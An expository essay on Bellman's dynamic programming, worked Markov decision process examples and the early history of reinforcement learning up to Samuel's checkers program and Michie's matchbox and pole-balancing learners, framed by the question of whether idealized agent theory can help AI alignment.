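# Bellman's dynamic programming, reinforcement learning, and the case for idealized agent theory in AI alignment

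## What are a Markov decision process and the Bellman equation?

Dynamic programming is a mathematical method for making a series of decisions when each one affects later choices. Richard Bellman and others developed it in the 1950s as a theory of ideal decisions. About three decades later, it became the standard theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which machines learn from reward. Some researchers in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want, hope that their own mathematical models of ideal agents will one day be useful in the same way.

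The older theory deals with one kind of problem, the Markov decision process, and solves it with one kind of equation, now called the Bellman equation. A small example shows both. Someone owns a machine that is either Good or Worn. Running it for a day when it is Good earns 10, and afterwards it is equally likely to be Good or Worn. Running it when it is Worn earns 4 and leaves it Worn. The owner can instead repair a Worn machine, which costs 2, earns nothing that day and makes the machine Good again. The owner has to decide whether the repair is worth paying for. An owner who looked only at today would never repair the machine, since running it earns 4 and repairing it loses 2.

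### The parts of the problem

At each step, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a single number that scores how things turn out. Here the agent is the owner, or a controller that the owner installs. The states are Good and Worn, the actions are run and repair, and the rewards are 10, 4 and −2. Everything outside the agent is its environment. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) count whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, even if the agent knows exactly how it works. This includes the calculation of the reward, because the reward defines the task. Sutton and Barto also warn designers to reward the goal itself rather than steps toward it, since a chess program that earns points for taking pieces may find a way to take pieces and lose the game.

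A Markov decision process (MDP) is a decision problem in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. The usual notation is $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with reward $r$. Running a Good machine gives a reward of 10 and leaves the machine Good or Worn with equal probability, so $p(\text{Good}, 10 \mid \text{Good}, \text{run}) = p(\text{Worn}, 10 \mid \text{Good}, \text{run}) = 1/2$.

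Given the current state, what happened earlier makes no difference to what happens next. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how one describes the state, not on the world. If a machine that has run for a year wears out faster than one fresh from repair, "Good" is too coarse a description, and the state has to include the machine's age. Van Roy (2024), in *Foundations for Reinforcement Learning*, lecture notes for a Stanford course on aligning superintelligence, points out that one can take the entire history of actions and observations as the state. This makes any environment an MDP, but no state ever occurs twice.

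The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole future, with later rewards usually counting for less. The total from time $t$ onwards is the return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The number $\gamma$ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the discount. In the machine problem it is 0.9, so a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes from the present action, 9 if from the next one, and 8.1 if from the one after that. Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

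A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It may also randomise, in which case $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The value function $v_\pi(s)$ is an agent's average return if it starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. The value therefore depends on both the state and the policy. If repair is the better choice, a Worn machine is worth more to an owner who will repair it than to one who won't.

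### The two equations

The return from now on is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step on, or $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$. That is obvious from the formula above, and nearly everything else follows from it. Taking averages on both sides gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\,\bigr]$$

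In words, the value of a state is the average reward from the next step plus the discounted average value of the next state, where the policy chooses the action and the environment determines the probabilities of the outcomes. There is one such equation for each state, so we can find the values by solving linear equations instead of computing infinite sums. If the policy is never to repair, the equation for a Worn machine is $v(W) = 4 + 0.9\,v(W)$, so $v(W) = 40$. For a Good machine it is $v(G) = 10 + 0.9\,[\tfrac12 v(G) + \tfrac12 v(W)]$, so $v(G)$ is about 50.91.

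The Bellman equation for the best policy replaces the policy's choice of action with a maximum:

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\, v_*(s')\,\bigr]$$

In words: the value of a state to an agent that always acts as well as possible is whatever the best single action yields, counting both its average reward and the discounted average value of the states it leads to. For the machine this gives

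$$v_*(G) = 10 + 0.45\,\bigl[v_*(G) + v_*(W)\bigr], \qquad v_*(W) = \max\bigl\{\,4 + 0.9\,v_*(W),\;\; -2 + 0.9\,v_*(G)\,\bigr\}$$

with running on the left inside the maximum and repairing on the right.

An agent that knows these values can act optimally by looking only one step ahead. Since $v_*$ already includes the long-run consequences, the agent only has to compare the available actions by their immediate reward plus the discounted value of where they lead. Finding $v_*$ is harder. The maximum makes the equations nonlinear, and ordinary algebra can't solve them directly once there are many states.

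### Value iteration

One way to find the values is to treat the equation as an instruction. Start with any guess, put it into the right-hand side, and take what comes out on the left as the next guess. This is value iteration, and one pass over all the states is a sweep. Starting from zero for both states, the machine problem goes like this:

| Sweep | Value when Good | Worn: run | Worn: repair | Best when Worn |
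|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | −2 | run |
| 2 | 16.3 | 7.6 | 7 | run |
| 3 | 20.755 | 10.84 | 12.67 | repair |
| 4 | 25.04 | 15.40 | 16.68 | repair |
| limit | 62.76 | 53.03 | 54.48 | repair |

After each sweep, the value of Worn is the larger of the two middle numbers, so the values of (Good, Worn) are (10, 4), then (16.3, 7.6), then (20.755, 12.67).

The best action changes at the third sweep because a repair needs three steps to be worthwhile. Van Roy proves that, if the first guess is zero, the numbers after sweep $k$ are the best that any agent could expect with exactly $k$ steps left. With one step left, a repair is a loss with no later gain. With two steps left, a repair followed by one good run is worth $-2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 7$, which is less than the $4 + 0.9 \times 4 = 7.6$ from two poor runs. With three steps left, the repaired machine has two steps in which to earn its 16.3,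 and repair becomes the better choice. The third sweep found this by adding one step in front of the two-step answers, without going through all the three-step plans. Dynamic programming in general is based on this idea of solving the smaller remainders of a problem once and reusing the answers.

To get the limit exactly, assume that repair is best when the machine is Worn and solve the two equations that remain. They give $v_*(G) = 9.1/0.145 \approx 62.76$ and $v_*(W) \approx 54.48$. The assumption holds up, since running a Worn machine once and acting well afterwards is worth only $4 + 0.9 \times 54.48 = 53.03$. (A rough check: an owner who always repairs has a Good machine two thirds of the time, so the average reward is 6 a step, and 6 a step for ever is worth 60 at this discount.)

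The sweeps converge because each one brings any two guesses at the values closer together. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in any state, then after one sweep on each they differ by at most $0.9d$. For any given action, the rewards are the same in both calculations and cancel out, leaving 0.9 times an average of gaps between the guesses, none larger than $d$. Choosing the best action cannot widen the difference, because if two lists of numbers differ by at most $0.9d$ entry by entry, so do their largest entries. A sweep leaves the true solution unchanged, so if one of the guesses is the true solution, the largest error of the other must shrink to at most 0.9 of its former size.

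In the machine problem, the largest error falls from 62.76 to 52.76, 46.88 and 42.00 over the first three sweeps. The same argument shows that there is only one solution. If there were two, a sweep would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together, which is impossible. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, credits the statistician David Blackwell with proving the general result in 1965.

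Convergence is guaranteed but slow when future rewards matter a lot. By Rawat's figures, cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes 44 sweeps at a discount factor of 0.9 and 459 at 0.99.

### Policy iteration

Ronald Howard published a different procedure, called policy iteration, in 1960. It starts with a complete policy and calculates that policy's values exactly from the fixed-policy equation. It then checks, one step ahead in every state, whether another action would do better. Wherever one would, the policy switches to that action, and the procedure repeats.

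In the machine example, the procedure starts with the policy of never repairing, whose values are 50.91 and 40. With one step of lookahead from Worn, repairing is worth $-2 + 0.9 \times 50.91 = 43.82$ and running is worth 40, so the policy switches to repair. The new policy's values are 62.76 and 54.48. Another one-step lookahead finds no improvement, so the procedure stops with the exact answer after evaluating only two policies.

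Repairing at every opportunity also beats the old policy, even though the calculation that favoured repair assumed that the owner would repair once and never again. If one repair beats the old policy, then repairing at the next opportunity too beats going back to the old policy at that point, and the same argument applies to every later opportunity. So each round produces a policy at least as good as the last in every state, and strictly better in some state unless the old one was already optimal. A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many non-random policies, so the improvements must end. They usually end quickly. Rawat gives 5 to 8 rounds as typical at a discount of 0.9, and hardly more at 0.99. A round takes more computation than a sweep, though, because it involves solving a full set of linear equations. Sutton and Barto describe value iteration as policy iteration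 with the evaluation cut down to a single sweep, and many methods between the two also work.

The best choice depends on how much the owner cares about the future. By the same equations, repair is better only if the discount factor is above two thirds. At 0.6, for example, the owner should run the Worn machine forever.

### What the method costs

Both procedures calculate from $p$, so nobody has to run the machine, but somebody has to know that a Good machine wears out half the time. If the true chance of wearing out were above eight in nine, repair would not be worth its price, and an owner who relied on the figure of one half would keep paying for it. The probabilities can be laborious to compute even when all the rules are known. In Sutton and Barto's blackjack example, a player who stops at 14 wins with some definite probability for each card the dealer shows, and one has to compute all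 such probabilities before dynamic programming can begin. Later methods such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, do not need these probabilities.

The other difficulty is the number of states. Bellman called this the "curse of dimensionality". In his example, recounted by Rawat, treating ten successive decisions with ten possible settings each as one big problem gives $10^{10}$ combinations, which would take 2.77 million hours to evaluate at one a second. Dynamic programming avoids this by taking the decisions one at a time, but the number of states still typically grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. A workshop with fifty machines and a single repair crew has $2^{50}$ states, about a million billion, and every sweep has to visit each of them. The owner cannot plan for each machine separately, because the machines share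 the crew.

Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states. Sutton and Barto correctly say that a computer updating a million states a second would need over a thousand years for one sweep, but this greatly understates the time, which is about three million years. They still defend dynamic programming, arguing that large state sets are hard for every exact method and that searching through policies directly would be much worse. Rawat gives the example of a problem with 50 states and 50 actions in each. It has around $10^{85}$ policies, but Howard's policy iteration solves it in a handful of rounds. As of 2018, Sutton and Barto estimated that ordinary computers could handle MDPs with millions of states.

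An agent that plays backgammon by solving Bellman's equation exactly is therefore a fiction, though a precisely defined one. Sutton and Barto regard optimal behaviour in general as an ideal that real agents can only approximate, yet they build their account of learning around it. An idealized agent model describes mathematically how an agent would act without some real limit, such as ignorance of its world or finite computing power. One example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an agent that plans across all computable worlds. Agent foundations is the part of alignment research that seeks a mathematical theory of agents before, or apart from, work on particular systems.

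## What was dynamic programming built for in the 1950s?

The people who first wrote equations of the kind used in dynamic programming were trying to save coal, test munitions and stock spare parts, and Bellman's best-known early problem was about dropping atomic bombs. Dynamic programming is therefore not as close a precedent for agent foundations as it would be if its founders had studied ideal agents with no use in mind and the uses had come later. It can look as if they did, because the mathematics describes perfect choices by someone who knows all the odds. There is some basis for that reading, since Bellman also took the equations well beyond what his clients needed.

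### Reservoirs, munitions and spare parts

In the winter of 1939–40 France was at war with Germany and short of coal. Pierre Massé, an engineer at hydroelectric works in the Pyrenees, wanted a rule for how much water to send through the turbines each month and how much to keep. Any water he released would save coal immediately but would no longer be available to save coal later. The historian of economics Judy Klein, who tells this story in *Rules of Action for War and Recursive Optimization* (2007), describes the end of summer as the hardest time to decide. Three autumns in four were wet, so a full reservoir would probably overflow and waste water, but an empty one would leave the network short of power if the autumn was dry.

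Massé's rule was to release more water as long as the next unit would save more coal today than it could be expected to save if kept. The expected saving from keeping water is hard to calculate because it depends on later decisions. Massé calculated it backwards, starting from an assumed value at some future date and working month by month to the present. The further back he went, the less the assumption mattered. In the terms of a Markov decision process, the water level is part of the state, and Massé was computing how much the value function rises with each extra unit of water. For data, he could use his industry colleagues' work on the probability distribution of river flows and how each month's flow depended on the previous one. He devised the method in 1940 and published it in full in 1944.

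During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked on quality control for the US military. In his sequential analysis, an inspector tests items one at a time and decides after each whether to accept the batch, reject it or test another item. If testing a shell destroys it, each test avoided saves a shell. Wald's group made the procedure simple enough to build into an adding machine. In 1948 Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick reworked it at the RAND Corporation, the US Air Force's think tank in California. They expressed the value of continuing to test in terms of the best decision after the next result, the same step that leads to Bellman's equation.

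Arrow returned to RAND in 1950 for a Navy-funded project on inventories, with Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak. The military already had a rule for spare parts: when the stock falls to a low level $s$, order enough to bring it up to $S$. The three asked which $s$ and $S$ would cost least, given uncertain demand, a fixed cost for each order and a penalty for running out. Their 1951 paper set out the equation and suggested numerical methods, but did not give a solution. In *The genesis of 'optimal inventory policy'*, Arrow (2002) said that he seemed to have no records from the time.

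Massé did not know of Wald's work, and Arrow's group had not yet seen Massé's. People with similar practical problems had independently arrived at similar mathematics. In 1957 Arrow credited Massé and Wald with the underlying principle and Bellman with being the first to see how general it was.

### The gold-mining problem

Bellman was a Stanford mathematician with a strong interest in number theory when he began spending his summers at RAND. In 1949 he asked a colleague there, Ed Paxson, what RAND was interested in, and Paxson suggested multistage decision processes. Bellman tells this story in his autobiography, and his co-author Dreyfus published excerpts from it as *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (2002).

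In 1951 Bellman worked on a problem that he later published as a puzzle about gold. Someone owns two mines, Anaconda with $x$ units of gold and Bonanza with $y$, and one delicate machine. If the owner uses the machine in Anaconda, then with probability $p$ it extracts a fraction $r$ of the gold there and survives. Otherwise it extracts nothing and breaks for good. In Bonanza the probability is $q$ and the fraction is $s$. The owner chooses a mine, and chooses again each time the machine survives. The problem is to find the sequence of choices that yields the most gold on average.

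The puzzle makes little sense as mining because it was really about bombing, as Klein (2007) explains in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*. The machine stood for a bomber with an atomic bomb, the mines for two enemy targets and the gold for damage. Atomic bombs were scarce, and the analysts gave no credit for a bomb lost with its aircraft before reaching the target. RAND was comparing bombers and plans for repeated strikes that summer, and the gold mines were a version that Bellman could publish. Bellman himself wrote that the equation came from "multi-strike analysis".

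If $f(x,y)$ is the average amount extracted under the best policy, it satisfies

$$f(x,y) = \max\bigl\{\,p\,[\,rx + f((1-r)x,\,y)\,],\;\; q\,[\,sy + f(x,\,(1-s)y)\,]\,\bigr\}$$

The value of each option is the chance that the machine survives, multiplied by the sum of the gold from this attempt and the value of what remains. This is a Bellman equation in which the chance of survival serves as the discount factor.

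The best policy turns out to be short. Choose Anaconda when

$$\frac{p\,r\,x}{1-p} > \frac{q\,s\,y}{1-q}$$

and Bonanza when the inequality goes the other way. In words, go where the expected haul is largest relative to the risk of losing the machine. To see why, compare the two possible orders of one visit to each mine. Anaconda first gives $prx + pq\,sy$ on average, and Bonanza first gives $qsy + pq\,rx$. In both cases the machine survives both visits with probability $pq$ and leaves the same gold behind, so nothing that happens later affects the comparison. Anaconda first is better if $prx(1-q) > qsy(1-p)$, which is the rule rearranged.

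Suppose Anaconda holds 100 units, and the machine takes half of them on each attempt but survives only 60% of the time. Bonanza holds 60 units, and the machine takes a third of them and survives 90% of the time. The first attempt would bring in an average of 30 units at Anaconda and 18 at Bonanza. Dividing each average by the chance of losing the machine gives ratios of $30/0.4 = 75$ for Anaconda and $18/0.1 = 180$ for Bonanza, so the machine should start in Bonanza. After three successful visits, Bonanza's ratio has dropped to 53, and the machine should move to Anaconda.

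The function $f$ has no comparably simple formula. With these numbers it comes to about 69 units, which is easiest to find by following the rule and adding up the expected hauls. Bellman wrote that he had never before seen an equation whose solution was easier to state as an action than as the unknown function. Klein adds that the Air Force was more interested in what to do than in the exact damage to expect, and that experience usually suggests a sensible first guess at a policy, while a first guess at a value is arbitrary.

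Bellman turned this into a general technique, which he called approximation in policy space. In his 1954 survey, *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, he starts with a simple policy, computes its value and then applies the equation repeatedly. The values can only rise or stay the same. In the machine-repair problem, the sweeps would start from the values of never repairing instead of from zero. The short rule for the mines did not generalise as well. Samuel Karlin and Harold Shapiro soon found a counterexample among more complicated decision processes.

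### Bellman's own account

Bellman's autobiography makes the work sound more like pure mathematics under another name. He writes that he needed a name for it in the autumn of 1950. The Secretary of Defense, a man named Wilson, hated the word "research" and would have liked "mathematical" even less. Bellman chose "programming" to hide that he was doing mathematics, and added "dynamic" because nobody could use that word as an insult.

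The dates don't fit, because Charles Wilson became Secretary of Defense in January 1953, and George Marshall held the post in the autumn of 1950. Bellman can't simply have misremembered the year he chose the name, because John von Neumann submitted Bellman's paper "On the Theory of Dynamic Programming" to the National Academy of Sciences in June 1952, before Wilson took office. Bellman may have attached a later annoyance to an earlier decision. The choice of "programming" can be explained without the story anyway. As Klein points out, it was the ordinary military word for planning, and George Dantzig was already using it for his linear programming, a method of allocating limited resources. The word "planning" had associations with communism.

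Other parts of the account are easier to believe. In 1952 Bellman gave up a tenured post at Stanford for RAND because he wanted to apply his research to "the problems of contemporary society". Yet he then spent much of his time studying the equations themselves. With Sherman Lehman he worked out a continuous version of the gold-mining problem, in which the owner can divide the machine between the mines in any proportion and change the proportions at every instant, which is impossible with a bomber. But the exercise helped connect dynamic programming with the calculus of variations, the older mathematics of finding optimal curves. Klein traces Bellman's later work on controlling rockets partly to this connection. Bellman says he should have seen the application to control several years earlier.

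He also says that he came to computation reluctantly, having learned as a student to regard numerical solutions as "the last resort of an incompetent mathematician". He changed his mind as digital computers became available, and came to believe that theories should be judged by their numerical results. Klein gives computation a larger role from the start. The publications partly support her: Bellman spoke about computational problems in dynamic programming at a symposium in 1953, the year RAND's own computer began operating.

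### What the theory took for granted

Bellman's survey began as a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in September 1953. He said the theory was for problems such as planning production lines, scheduling patients at a clinic, replacing factory machinery, training workers, and stocking shops and military bases. Speaking as a "practical man", he then argued that a decision-maker needs to know only a policy and doesn't have to choose a whole sequence of decisions in advance.

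Bellman derived his equations from what he called the principle of optimality, which is that whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to. When a colleague objected that the principle was not rigorous, Bellman replied that it wasn't even precise, and that a good principle should guide the intuition.

The theory idealized the decision-maker. In the 1954 survey, the decision-maker knows the current state and the probability of every outcome of every action, and has a single number to maximize. Bellman also introduced a process with infinitely many stages, which he called "fictitious" and used because it simplified the mathematics.

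At RAND, other people had to supply the probabilities and the objective that the theory assumed. RAND hired Bell Telephone Laboratories to calculate how likely various bombers were to evade anti-aircraft missiles. By 1950 Paxson's group had computed expected results for over 400,000 bomber configurations, although only two nuclear bombs had ever been used in war. Choosing the objective was no easier. The Air Force criticized some RAND analysts for measuring success by expected damage or the probability of victory without counting the lives of aircrews.

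Dynamic programming in the 1950s idealized what the agent knows but treated computation as scarce. Bellman designed the method to avoid calculations that he knew no machine could finish. Military clients elsewhere had the same concern. At the Carnegie Institute of Technology, a team with Air Force and Navy contracts had to produce decision rules that someone could actually compute (Klein, *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies at the Carnegie Institute*, 2015).

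### Learning

Some of this group also thought about learning. In the summer of 1951, while working on the gold mines, Bellman studied an equation from "learning processes" with Harris and Shapiro. He recalled that they wrote a long paper and never published it, though in 1952 RAND issued a paper by the three on equations in decision processes. Bellman ends his 1954 survey by mentioning the "very difficult mathematical problems" of learning. His bibliography includes articles from *Psychological Review* by William Estes and by Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller. These articles model how the behaviour of people and animals changes with experience, but they don't provide a method for a machine to improve.

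Some of the other work he listed was closer to decision-making. Selmer Johnson and Karlin wrote about the best way to sample from two populations. An experimenter who doesn't know which of two options is better learns something from each trial, but trials of the worse one give poorer results on average. A good policy has to take both into account.

By about 1958 Bellman was working on adaptive control, in which a controller starts with incomplete information and learns more as it acts. Klein's example is a missile or rocket that corrects its own path while parts of its state remain hidden. Dynamic programming can handle such a problem if the state includes the controller's current beliefs.

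Suppose the owner in the repair problem doesn't know whether a Good machine wears out on half of all days or on 95% of them, and considers the two equally likely. If the machine runs for a day and is still Good, the odds become ten to one in favour of the lower figure. The new state is "Good, with odds of ten to one". From the starting state, the chance of wear on the first day is 72.5%, the average of the two possibilities. All the probabilities are known again, so the Bellman equation applies. Its solution also includes the value of what the owner can learn from running a repaired machine, since repairs pay at 50% wear but not at 95%.

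This is learning, but the owner has to begin with a list of possible machines and a probability for each. Every combination of machine condition and odds is now a separate state, which makes the curse of dimensionality worse. The owner also still has to work out, before gaining any experience, how to respond to anything that might happen. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which improved by playing, came from a different line of work.

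### From stochastic games to mail-order catalogues

Some of the theory did come from questions without an obvious client. In his survey, Bellman discusses a game in which two players keep betting until one is ruined, and cites Lloyd Shapley's recent paper, "Stochastic Games" (1953). In Shapley's games, two players move from state to state, their joint choices determine the probabilities of the next state, and each round has some chance of being the last. Shapley proved that every state has a definite value and that both players can play optimally by looking only at the current state. His proof relies on errors shrinking with each step, which is also why value iteration converges. If one player has no choices, the game becomes a Markov decision process in which the chance of the game ending replaces the discount. Bellman named such processes in "A Markovian Decision Process" (1957), a paper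 on how the values behave as the number of stages grows.

Policy iteration has a much more commercial origin. Howard (1960) presented it with artificial examples in *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*, a book that grew out of his 1958 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Howard (2002) described the real application in *Comments on the Origin and Application of Markov Decision Processes*, a recollection first published in 1978. The retailer Sears, Roebuck wanted to know which customers should receive its catalogues. Howard's model sorted customers into about 50 states, and a customer's state could change every season. The reward was the profit from a customer's orders minus the cost of the catalogues, and the transition probabilities came from the company's mechanical addressing system.

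Value iteration on a vacuum-tube computer produced a policy different from the one Sears had been using. The new policy accounted for a catalogue's effect on what a customer would do in later seasons, so it didn't maximize the immediate return on each mailing. The predicted gain was a few percent, or several million dollars a year. Sears tried the policy on a group of customers whose purchases it monitored closely, then on the full list, and the results were close to the predictions. This is better evidence of practical value than we have for the gold-mining rule. The gold-mining problem came from bombing studies, but that doesn't tell us whether anyone used the answer to plan a raid.

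The Sears application led to an important piece of theory. It made Howard suspect that he could find the best policy without value iteration, and after about six months he worked out how. He said that he hadn't known of Bellman's ideas about policy iteration, though his adviser might have. In the 1954 survey's version, Bellman computes the exact value of only the starting policy and then makes ordinary sweeps, while Howard computes the exact value of each new policy.

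### How much use the theory got

Howard could not publish the Sears case at the time because it was confidential. By 1978 he regretted that Markov decision processes had become mainly a subject for mathematicians. The only other significant application he knew of was in metals futures, and that was secret too. He thought that few people both knew the models and encountered problems suited to them. In 2002 he was more optimistic, because shops and websites were recording the kind of data that Sears had to extract from addressing plates.

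In *Has dynamic programming improved decision making?*, the economist John Rust (2018) calls the theory's original motivation "eminently practical" and credits dynamic programming with transforming economics, where it became a standard tool for modelling behaviour. But he could name only a few cases in which it had demonstrably improved real decisions by people or firms. He blames the size of realistic problems, and even more the difficulty of turning poorly defined problems into mathematics.

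One example is financial planning software with more than 100,000 customers. Its founder says dynamic programming is essential to it, but no one had measured whether the customers were better off. Software and advice for pricing airline seats and hotel rooms had become an industry worth over \$10 billion a year, but Rust knew of no firm in it that definitely used dynamic programming to set prices. Such pricing looks like an ideal application, since an empty seat or room is worthless once the date has passed, though he suspected that simpler rules might come close to the optimum.

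Specialists often made more progress by changing the method to fit the problem. Rust describes an approximation for a steel company's inventory that solves about 9,000 two-variable problems instead of one problem with 18,000 variables. According to *The communities of sequential decision problems*, Warren Powell adapted Bellman's framework to large resource-allocation problems in the 1990s by using the fact that each additional unit of a resource tends to be worth less than the one before.

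Rust's count is probably too low, for the reason Howard gave. Firms have little incentive to publish methods that make them money, and the Sears policy was in use for years before outsiders could read about it. The count also depends on what one includes. Rust mentions satellite navigation, which millions of people use every day, as an easy example of finding the best route. But secrecy doesn't explain what Rust regards as the main obstacle, which is that so many decisions are hard to write down as states, probabilities and rewards. He still expected practical use to grow quickly as computers and algorithms improved.

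## How did machines learn by trial and error without Bellman?

For about thirty years, researchers built machines that learned from reward and punishment without using Bellman's equations. They took their ideas from animal psychology and board games. Some researchers still arrived at the central step in Bellman's method, valuing a situation by the situations that follow it.

In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike stated what he called the law of effect: an animal becomes more likely to repeat its response to a situation if satisfaction follows, and less likely if discomfort follows. In 1948 Alan Turing designed a machine on this principle. When the machine had no instruction for a situation, it would choose one at random and record it tentatively. A pain signal would cancel all the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal would make them permanent. Turing did little more with the idea.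 In *Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges*, Barto (2019), co-author of the field's standard textbook, credits Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark with first simulating this kind of learning in a neural network on a digital computer, in 1954.

### Samuel's checkers player

Arthur Samuel of IBM spent his spare time on a checkers program that improved with practice. He had a learning version in 1955 and showed it on television in February 1956. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel explains that he preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on the learning. The program couldn't search the whole game, which he estimated would involve about $10^{40}$ choices of moves.

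Instead, the program judged positions with a formula called the scoring polynomial. Each term measured one feature of the board, such as how many squares a side could move to or how many kings it had in the centre, and had a coefficient that set how much the feature counted. Samuel fixed the term for piece advantage himself. The program used 16 other terms at a time from a list of 38, and replaced those that proved unhelpful.

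To choose a move, the program looked at least three moves ahead, and further if captures were pending. It applied the formula to the position at the end of each line of play and worked backwards, assuming it would always choose the highest score and its opponent the lowest. Suppose it has two possible moves. After the first, the opponent can reach positions scored 5 or −2, and after the second, positions scored 1 or 3. The first move is worth −2 and the second 1, so the program plays the second. The current position then gets a backed-up score of 1.

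The program also learned by comparing the backed-up score with the score the formula had given its position one turn earlier. If the earlier score was −1 and the backed-up score was 1, the difference, which Samuel called delta, was 2. The formula had apparently underrated the earlier position, so the terms that had raised its score deserved more weight and the terms that had lowered it deserved less. The program recorded how often each term's sign agreed with delta's, and set the coefficients from these correlations. If this worked perfectly, scoring the current board would be as good as looking ahead to the end of the game.

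Researchers now call this bootstrapping, which means correcting an estimate with another estimate instead of a final outcome. Samuel saw a logical difficulty in measuring the formula's accuracy only with the formula itself. He relied on the fact that a score matters less the further ahead the program looks, because more of the evaluation comes from the search. The formula could also become consistent but useless. For example, a formula that merely counted the squares on the checkerboard would give every position the same score and never need correcting. The fixed term for piece advantage prevented this and defined the program's goal. Samuel noted that if the sign of that term were reversed, the program would get better at giving its pieces away.

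For practice, Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its coefficients after every move, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. After Alpha failed three times, the program set Alpha's largest coefficient to zero to get it out of a dead end. Otherwise, game results didn't change the coefficients.

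Samuel also tried a simpler method, rote learning, in which the program stored positions on tape with their backed-up scores. If a search three moves deep ended at a stored position whose score came from another three-move search, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. At first, it could take too long to finish a won game, because every path it examined eventually led to a win. Samuel fixed this by shrinking each score slightly every time the program backed it up a move, so a quick win scored higher than a slow one. A discount factor has the same effect in Bellman's equation.

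### How good was it?

The first test of the adjustable formula lasted 28 games. Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its play improved from extremely poor to what Samuel's human testers called better than average. But the learning was erratic, partly because a sudden rise in Alpha's score could mean either that the formula had underrated the position or that the opponent had blundered. Samuel reduced the corrections made after such rises, along with making other changes, and in the next 28 games Alpha won 18, drew 6 and lost 4. Since Beta kept inheriting Alpha's improvements, these results are a better measure of how steadily the program learned than of how well it played. The program became a better player than Samuel after 8 to 10 hours of machine time, but after the first 28 games it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a corner.

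The program soon had a reputation for playing better than it did. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, who described himself as a master, and press reports gave the impression that computers had conquered checkers. Schaeffer and Lake (1996) write in *Solving the Game of Checkers* that Nealey had never got beyond the class below master and lost because of a trivial mistake. A year later he won a match against the program without losing a game. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel (1967) reports that the program drew five games and lost one in a series against Nealey, possibly the same match.

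In 1965 the program played Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were then competing for the world championship. Schaeffer and Lake say that it lost all four of its games against each player. Samuel mentions only Hellman, who won all four games played by mail but drew another that was played hurriedly in person. The two accounts are consistent if the draw was an extra game.

The program that lost to Hellman got its coefficients from about 150,000 positions in published games between strong players, not from playing itself. For each position, Samuel counted how often each term favoured the book move over the alternatives. This was much faster than self-play, at 300 to 600 moves a minute instead of about one, and gave the program a correct answer for every position. But the program was no longer learning by trial and error, so its losses to Hellman are poor evidence of how far self-play alone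 could have taken it.

### Matchboxes and a balancing pole

In the early 1960s, the British researcher Donald Michie built a much simpler learning machine out of matchboxes. It played noughts and crosses and always went first. Each of about 300 boxes stood for a position in which the machine had to move, with rotations and reflections counted as the same position. The box held coloured beads, with a different colour for each possible move. Michie found the box for the current position, took out a bead at random and played the move that matched its colour.

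After a win, he put each bead back in its box with three more of the same colour. After a draw he added one, and after a loss he left out the beads that had been played. Suppose the opening box contains four beads each for the centre, a corner and an edge. The machine opens in the centre with a probability of 1 in 3. A win from that opening raises the probability to 7 in 15, and a loss lowers it to 3 in 11. Later positions started with fewer beads per move, so a single result changed the odds more for moves near the end of the game, which were also the most likely to have decided it.

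When a result comes only at the end, it is hard to tell how much credit or blame each earlier action deserves. Marvin Minsky named this the credit-assignment problem in 1961. Michie's machine faced this problem, and it rewarded or punished every move in the game, whether the move was good or bad, relying on many games to average out the mistakes. Samuel's program could adjust its formula during a game, because each later position provided a new score.

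In 1968 Michie and R. A. Chambers applied the matchbox idea to a control problem. In their program, BOXES, a simulated cart with a pole hinged to its top runs on a short track. At every step the controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. The controller fails when the pole falls too far or the cart reaches the end of the track. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turning. These four numbers vary continuously, so the controller can't have a separate entry for every state. Michie and Chambers divided the position and angle into five ranges each, and the speed and rate of turning into three each, which makes $5 \times 5 \times 3 \times 3 = 225$ boxes.

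Each box had one current choice, left or right, and kept it until the next failure. It recorded how long the controller survived after making each choice there, with older results gradually counting for less. When the pole fell, the program updated the record and scored both choices. The score for left was

$$\frac{L + K\,T}{n + K}$$

where $n$ is the number of times the box had chosen left, $L$ is the total survival time after those choices, $T$ is a target based on how long recent attempts had lasted, and $K$ is a constant. The box then used whichever choice had the higher score.

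The target encouraged the program to try neglected choices. Suppose $K$ is 2 and the target is 30 steps. A box has chosen left eight times and survived for an average of 20 steps, so left scores $(160+60)/10 = 22$. It has chosen right once and survived for only 10 steps, but right scores $(10+60)/3 \approx 23.3$. The box will choose right next time, because one bad result is weak evidence. Further bad results would lower right's score below left's.

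### Pleasure-seeking neurons

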